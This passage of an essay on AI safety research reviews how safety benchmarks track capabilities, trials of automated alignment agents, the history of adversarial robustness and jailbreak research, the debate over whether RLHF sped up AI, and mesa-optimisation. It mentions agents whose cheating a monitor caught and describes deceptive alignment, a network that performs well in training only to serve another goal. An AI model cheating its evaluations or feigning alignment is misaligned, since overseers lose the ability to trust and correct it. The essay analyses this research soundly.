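With only two capabilities tests that rise together, PC₁ gives each a weight of 1/√2. Model A's rescaled results are −1.41 and −1.12, so its score is (−1.41 − 1.12)/√2 = −1.79. The models rank in the same order on the ethics quiz as on the capabilities score, except that C and D are swapped. Those two models each differ by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, Σd² = 30 and the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −50%. A company could therefore raise its ethics score by building a larger model,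 but it would need another method to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

The real results varied as widely.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
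| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have used on chatbots | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

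For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capabilities, and results on most of these also rose with the computing power used in training.

The choice of score can change which model looks better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the accuracy term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the Brier score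 makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the accuracy term.

### What the correlations can't settle

Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark with a low correlation is not necessarily good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A particular method may still be useful when the correlation is high. If researchers apply a new technique to a model and the model then repeats fewer misconceptions, they may have achieved something that scaling would not have. Ren and colleagues reply that this only works if people keep comparing methods on the same model, and that such norms have usually broken down. They mention that Google DeepMind reported results from part of a bias benchmark as safety metrics, although the benchmark's creators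 had included that part only for comparison.

A technique could improve a benchmark that has a low correlation with capabilities and still make models more capable. Researchers could not tell this from the correlations, so they would have to test the same model's capabilities before and after applying the technique.

The study also left out transparency, anomaly detection and backdoors because they lacked well-established benchmarks, although Hendrycks had recommended all three. Its figures cover chat models available by 2024, and Ren and colleagues say developers should recheck such correlations as training methods change.

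Ren and colleagues showed that benchmarks of human preference mostly track capabilities. They went further than their data when they called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning. Alignment theorists such as Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that human preference for a chatbot measured its alignment, and Ren and colleagues say that current benchmarks may miss the failures these theorists worry about.

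### Automated researchers and clear metrics

According to *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, the second Pragmatic AI Safety post, machine learning researchers are well equipped to make progress on a goal once somebody has defined it empirically, made it tractable and given people a reason to pursue it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this claim with AI agents in place of people. In their experiment, run largely at Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, all of which already had public benchmarks.

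Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tested it on a small open model, using one processor for about 30 minutes. They then shared the result with the other agents and started again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model went from 40% to 70% on a test with a maximum of 100%, the score was (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such scores by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not do well by improving on only one test.

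The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports the old worry about research that optimises for a single score. In a small test on sycophancy, agents that could not read each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's view that such problems suit collective work, though the test compared only two runs. A monitor caught a small amount of cheating, none of it in the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

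Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents found a better method for all seven failures that these people addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

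In an early trial on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These results support the claim that safety problems with good metrics can use much more labour. But they weaken the case for recruiting a third of machine learning researchers to do that work, because agents may do much of it more cheaply. People would then be more useful for finding new failures and building the benchmarks. The results provide little evidence about capabilities externalities, because Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model clearly less capable but not those that made it more capable.

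They also chose problems for which a benchmark can show whether a method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Even without attempting sabotage, agents doing this research could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and leave developers confident in a system that is not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such research. One example they give of it is scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 among the problems ready for experiments.

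## Adversarial robustness as a machine learning subfield

Machine learning researchers have taken up adversarial robustness more fully than any other safety problem, so it is a good test of whether the research practices Hendrycks recommended lead to solutions.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify pictures it had previously classified correctly. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. Some also use the term for anything an attacker designs to make a model fail, including jailbreaks.

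### A problem with a score

Most of this research has one formal goal. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and f the classifier. An attacker may add any change δ that alters no pixel value by more than a fixed bound ε. The classifier is robust on that picture if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this holds. Researchers usually measure it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with ε = 8/255. If a pixel's red, green and blue values run from 0 to 255, the attacker can move each of them by at most 8.

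Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the researchers who introduced this version, including Ian Goodfellow, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. The limit on how much a picture can change makes evaluation easy. A tiny change should not turn a cat into a dog, so a tester knows the right label for every altered picture without asking anyone to check it. Any laboratory can run the test on public data, and the result is a single percentage that other researchers can try to beat.

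But nobody can check every permitted change, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Flammarion and colleagues, 2020) notes that exact calculation is impractical even for very simple networks. Instead, testers have a program search for a harmful change to each picture and count the model as robust wherever the search fails. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 unaltered pictures and the search finds harmful changes for 30 of those 90. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. If a better search finds harmful changes for 55, the true figure is at most 35%. Every score is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a poor search makes a defence look more robust than it is.

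The most successful defence, adversarial training, makes this search part of the training. Its aim is to find the internal values θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each picture, a program looks for the permitted change that harms the model most, and the model then learns to give the altered picture its original label.

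### Paper counts and robust accuracy

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at over 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

Croce and colleagues started the RobustBench leaderboard in October 2020 to compare defences under the same set of four automatic attacks, called AutoAttack. The leaderboard includes results for CIFAR-10.

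| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in October 2020 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress on the formal problem, but it has slowed. The leading result in April 2026 came from a 2024 paper. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was about 43%.

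In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of computing power. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI processors. They estimate from a small test with people that human accuracy is also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fit their original labels. This disproves the benchmark's assumption that a change within the bound never alters the right answer.

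After more than ten years of work, machine learning researchers have not solved a deliberately easy version of the problem. The difficulty of the problem may explain this more than their methods do, since no comparable group has tried another approach.

Robustness research has probably not sped up capabilities much, because robust models usually do worse on unaltered data. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of undefended ones, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets. A company that doesn't expect attacks therefore has a reason not to use the defences. Croce and colleagues do mention benefits outside security, such as better generalisation to new data.

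### Defences that failed when others tested them

Many published defences were much weaker than their creators believed. A search for harmful changes normally follows the gradient, which shows how altering each pixel would affect the model's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient. The usual search failed against these seven, but modified searches could still find harmful changes.

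Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from papers at leading conferences. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence also tried to design an attack specifically against it. About a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the 13 gave no protection. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so this doesn't give an overall failure rate, but Croce and Hein's larger sample suggests that the problem was widespread.

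In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) worried most that these defences failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, although their creators had argued at length that they did not. He explained that proper testing is hard and that each of the three conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defences at a time, with too few qualified reviewers. Researchers who break their own defence after six months of work have nothing to publish. He thought reviewers made this worse by rejecting papers with modest claims and favouring defences that supposedly worked against every kind of attacker.

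Hendrycks and Woodside listed the need to convince anonymous reviewers as one of machine learning's strengths, but reviewers in this subfield accepted many defences that did not work. Other machine learning researchers could then find the mistakes because the goal was exact and, in all 13 cases that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the defences' creators shared their code. The subfield passes Aaronson's test for a science because its researchers can find out when they are wrong, though often only after publication.

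### Stop signs and real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, argued that the formal problem did not match any real threat they could find. Researchers often justified it with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but such an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream boxing matches try to fool automatic copyright filters, but they can crop or re-film the picture without hiding the changes, because their viewers only want to see the fight.

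A change can also be hard to see and still break the formal limit. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it may change many pixel values a lot. When Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for handwritten digits by altering only the background, which left the digits readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

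An attacker could also keep submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. According to RobustBench, the undefended model misclassifies one unaltered picture in 19, while the 2018 model with adversarial training misclassifies one in eight.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give this. He thought the right balance depends on how often attackers will be present where people use the model. Suppose a share p of all pictures come from attackers who keep within the bound. The undefended model is then right 94.78(1 − p)% of the time, and the 2018 model is right 87.14(1 − p) + 44.04p% of the time, so the defence is worth having only if p is more than about 15%. For the leader in April 2026 the threshold is about 1.5%, or about 8% if the alternative is a modern undefended model that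 is nearly always right. The lower threshold is a useful improvement, but only against attackers who keep within the benchmark's bound.

The history of adversarial robustness shows how a benchmark can divert research on a safety problem from its purpose. Researchers chose the bound on changes to an input because it made scoring easy. Others then competed to raise the score, and many described a higher score as better security without asking who would attack this way. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best methods trained directly for the score and did not seem to work against other threats. People outside the subfield were not convinced that the threat was real. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but found that the subject "looks futuristic".

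Part of this criticism depends on what the research was for. Much of the early work was about why networks make mistakes that people don't, and had nothing to do with security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends this interest, treating robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. Croce and colleagues also argue that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for security. A model that fails when the attacker can barely alter a picture will also fail when the attacker can do more. This is a good reason to keep the benchmark as a minimum test, but not to spend most of the subfield's effort on it. The criticism came from prominent people inside machine learning, yet eight years later RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark of robustness, according to *VanillaBench*.

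### Language models

Researchers have since turned to attacks on language models, which are closer to real threats but much harder to score. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

Harmful answers have no formal definition, and people without expertise can't easily judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. There is also no natural limit on the inputs an attacker may use, because a model should refuse to give such instructions however someone asks. But if every input counts, asking the model to repeat a harmful text is technically a successful attack, even though it reveals no new weakness.

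A program can adjust a pixel value slightly and see whether the error grows, but it can't adjust a word in the same way. People were still finding stronger attacks by hand than programs could find. Developers therefore train models mainly against known attacks and cannot prove that the models will resist others.

To evaluate a model's adversarial robustness, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether its answers are harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through all the harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also looks safe. Companies change their models without announcing it, so outsiders often cannot repeat a test.

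Unlearning, or removing something a model has learned, is a good example of the change. The original task was to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on a particular example, and researchers found exact solutions. Now they want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons while keeping its knowledge of biology, and no one can say exactly which knowledge to remove.

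Some researchers see the added difficulty as a sign that the field is finally working on the right problem. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but say security against the worst attacks has barely improved. They recommend that researchers state whether they want to expose a real weakness or advance scientific understanding, and that those seeking understanding choose well-defined problems. Gilmer and colleagues also asked for clear motives, but they mostly wanted more realistic problems. Researchers can have trouble finding problems that are both realistic and well defined, because the features that make a threat realistic, such as an attacker with no fixed limits, often make progress hard to measure.

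### What robustness research gave to safety

A defender of the subfield can reply that it taught people how to test safety claims. Its researchers learned to attack their own defences and to assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. They wrote guidelines for such tests, and in 2025 the American standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures that *Auto-ART* calls authoritative. These habits are useful for alignment too, because a model that behaves well with ordinary users may misbehave when someone tries to make it. But Rando and colleagues report that the first tests of some language model defences again overestimated their strength, so researchers have not applied these lessons consistently.

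The subfield also trained people who went on to work on the safety of language models. In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and others published a NeurIPS paper on whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way when a user constructs the worst possible input. Carlini and Javier Rando, lead author of the 2025 critique, both list Anthropic as their employer in the published version. These examples show that skills from robustness research carry over to safety work, but they don't show how many researchers made the move or whether they would have worked on safety anyway.

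## Learning from human feedback and the advance of capabilities

Unlike adversarial training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more useful to ordinary customers, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built chatbots with it. Alignment researchers did much of that work, and critics argue that it advanced AI capabilities more than safety.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

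For many tasks, nobody can write down the score that a reinforcement learning system should maximise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the system learn the score from people, who watched pairs of clips of its behaviour and chose the better one. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the clips lasted one or two seconds, and Christiano and colleagues asked people about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. They trained simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games without access to the real reward.

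Let R₁ and R₀ be the total rewards that a reward model assigns to the two clips, added up over every step. The model then predicts a person's choice with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₀)).

*B-Pref* (2021) identifies this as the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices. If R₁ = 3 and R₀ = 2, the probability is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system to maximize the learned reward.

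People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and so had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He hoped a working version would get them to study the harder problems, such as what to do when people cannot tell whether an action is good.

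### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In one example, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

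OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from the models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 of them. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the same formula as in 2017, except that the reward r(x, y) now applied to a whole answer y to a prompt x.

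In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that it gave that answer after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. It is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model that pursues the approximation too hard will find answers that score well without being good. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that β is 0.5 and training has made an answer eight times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, so making the answer that much more likely is worthwhile only if its reward is high enough to cover this.

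Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. The reinforcement learning run took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

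The improvements in safety were smaller. On tasks where the model should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better without that prompt and was much more toxic when asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and they called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. They also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

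InstructGPT was therefore an advance in alignment in the narrow sense of doing what users intend. It was also a cheap way to make a product much better, which is why its critics count it as capabilities research.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Ngo makes the most detailed case against this work in *What just happened?: Pragmatism and Pessimization*, published in August 2026. He worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and relies on his own memories and what colleagues told him. He uses "pragmatic alignment" for a culture in which people justified projects by their predicted effects on the arrival of AGI, and almost never challenged colleagues who misused such arguments. "Pessimization" is his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

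John Schulman, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, led OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, on roughly the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. In a comment on Ngo's essay, another OpenAI researcher said he had argued at the time that this justification was obviously bad.

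ChatGPT followed in 2022. A member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. It also used ideas from InstructGPT. Ngo considers its launch one of the events in the history of AI that most accelerated the field, because it brought in many billions of dollars.

Ngo finds the same pattern at DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving had worked on RLHF and debate at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper proposed a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building a more capable system to have something to align.

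Researchers had defended RLHF as a first step towards ways of supervising systems that people cannot judge unaided. Ngo says the next step mostly never happened, and Anthropic instead had AI systems do more and more of the judging. He thinks the RLHF papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person trying only to advance capabilities would have written.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

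Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He added that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of the same people worked there.

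Christiano answered that other differences mattered much more. ChatGPT was designed for conversation with ordinary users and was much easier to try than earlier models, which OpenAI had offered mainly to software developers. People had also failed to notice how good language models already were, and he expected them to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues. Comparisons he had seen between a supervised version of GPT-3 and a later RLHF version showed a real but modest difference.

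Ngo replies with a result from InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that its contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo says the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, citing the chart at the start of the paper. If that were right, RLHF would have beaten supervised learning with a model about a hundredth the size, and Christiano's claim would be hard to defend.

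But Ngo misread the chart. It shows how often contractors preferred each model to the same baseline, a supervised model with 175 billion parameters. The claim about the small model comes from a separate comparison with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues say that the two models "differ only by the fact that InstructGPT is fine-tuned on our human data". The small model had been through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so the result reflects the combined effect of both and doesn't show which mattered more.

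In a fairer test, between models of the same size, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time. This large advantage still counts against Christiano's claim that the method was only slightly better than imitation. It isn't decisive, since OpenAI could have collected more and better demonstrations.

Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, suggested that InstructGPT did well partly because it had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it. Ngo accepted that this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested this explanation by hiring contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced it. However, the new contractors came from the same agencies, so ordinary users might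 have judged differently.

Ngo also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. He also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The evidence suggests that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF, or how much less investors would have put into AI.

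### Would delay have made things worse?

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang. Christiano believed that most useful safety work will happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so he wanted progress to be slow at that stage.

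For example, suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and a dangerous method is delayed by three years. Developers will then have eight times as much hardware to run it on, so it may improve much faster once it exists.

*What just happened?* contains two objections to the overhang argument. The first is that safety researchers used it to defend speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, assuming that something else would limit progress later. After they had defended faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness this way, hardware supply was almost the only limit left, and ChatGPT then helped attract the money to expand it. Ngo's second objection is that many of the same people, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve their own software without new hardware.

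One reader replied that even this kind of self-improvement would go more slowly with less hardware, so an early start would still help, but conceded that the argument could fail if impressive early systems led people to invest more in hardware. That seems to have happened after ChatGPT, so the overhang argument is weakest in the case where Christiano relies on it most.

### What would have happened otherwise

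Estimates of how much safety work has sped up AI differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A reader of Ngo's essay estimated that the whole safety community brought it forward by two to four years at most. Neither estimate comes from a model that others could check.

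Christiano criticised Habryka's figure because people could make similar claims about many other causes, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Google's early decision not to scale up language models, and the surprising success of the models' network design. If each gets credit for most of the growth in AI investment, the shares add up to far more than 100%. This is a good reason to distrust any large estimate for a single cause, but it doesn't show that RLHF's share was small.

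He also thought that Schulman's team would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Ngo answers such arguments by saying that the "someone else" was usually another researcher who claimed to care about alignment. This weakens the case that RLHF was inevitable, because the three companies were not independent. Irving took his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind, and many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI. Their similar chatbots are therefore weak evidence of what companies without any safety researchers would have built.

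Another reply to Ngo is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, so any group that worked on both would have made more progress on capabilities. Publicity about the importance of AGI was also bound to attract some people who wanted to build it first. If this is right, self-deception is not needed to explain the outcome, and safety researchers may not have had a much better option.

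Ideas that researchers kept to themselves provide a little evidence on how long others would have taken to develop RLHF. The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step but, according to Ngo, did not publicise this widely for fear of speeding up AI. The technique became mainstream anyway, a little over a year later. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to WebGPT's justification had also urged an open research group to keep quiet about the technique, and is now unsure whether doing so made any difference. RLHF needed more engineering than a new kind of prompt, so it might have taken others longer to develop.

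Ngo accepts that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and his main complaint is about how people reasoned. He wants the community to assume that appeals to untestable alternatives are rationalisations unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. A critic replies that people who want to do good have to make such judgements, even badly, and that a strict rule would exclude too much useful work. The critic also argues that Ngo cannot discredit a strategy by pointing to its harms without estimating their size and the benefits that came with them.

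Sam Marks of Anthropic asked for the same accounting. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so he thinks fixing them will always make the products more valuable. He also said the situation could be worse. Current systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they reason in text that people can read, and they are somewhat useful on tasks without a clear score. Marks credits much of this to building AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck.

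A reader told Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper that applied RLHF to summarising text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had realised that a model gets worse if it is optimised too hard for the learned reward, and had measured when this happens. Ngo said this moved him towards thinking that the research had been a reasonable bet at the time. The example also shows that RLHF produced both better chatbots and some knowledge about a failure that matters to alignment theorists.

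### Machine learning or the company

The dispute conflates the decision to work on machine learning methods with the decision to work for a company that sells AI. The 2017 experiments were ordinary machine learning research, small and open for anyone to build on, and others did. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several simpler methods, including direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. Publishing a technique makes it easier for everyone to use, and its inventors have no say over who uses it.

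Developing a safety technique within machine learning speeds up capabilities only if the technique makes AI more useful. Machine learning researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, probably with little effect on capabilities. Hendrycks's rule that safety researchers should leave general capabilities to others would have allowed most of that work but ruled out much of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wherever its inventors worked.

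Other parts of the acceleration depended on companies. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, partly because he thought alignment research needed stronger models. As Ngo understands it, Christiano had opposed this strategy within OpenAI. Most of the prompts in InstructGPT's later training steps came from customers, so the work focused on what customers wanted. Releasing ChatGPT to the public was also a business decision, and OpenAI could have chosen not to do it. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid starting a race.

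Employment also affected what researchers said in public. Ngo could not find any public criticism Christiano made of OpenAI while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team. People therefore took Christiano's good judgement about alignment as support for OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo says he and most of his colleagues at OpenAI did no better.

A company can also keep its safety research private. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work reveals details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it also makes the models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. Such research uses machine learning methods, but outside researchers can't check it or build on it.

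Independent researchers who hold back can suffer in other ways. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, discussed several ways to get better results from language models, including letting them write out their thoughts. The group kept these ideas to itself and continued working on theory. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has improved since the start of 2026.

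## Putting alignment ideas into machine learning terms

Kulveit's group kept its ideas to itself, but other alignment researchers rewrote theirs for machine learning reviewers. They replaced arguments about future systems with the kinds of definitions and experiments that reviewers already knew how to judge. Richard Ngo, who did some of this rewriting, now thinks it was much less valuable than he once believed.

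### Mesa-optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether a trained system has a goal and, if so, what that goal is. MIRI supported the work, and one of the co-authors was Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on logical induction.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for parameter values that make a model perform well. The things an optimiser produces usually aren't optimisers themselves. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. However, training could produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. They call such a network a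 mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

Programmers choose a network's training objective but not the objective it learns. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. Inner alignment means getting the network's learned objective to match the training objective, and outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the programmers want.

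Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a network has learned what the training objective is but optimises for it only as a means to some other end. Such a network performs well for as long as doing so serves that end. Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour. In 2019 researchers had no reliable way to find an objective inside a large network, so a machine learning reviewer would have had little to check.

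### The agent that ran past the coin

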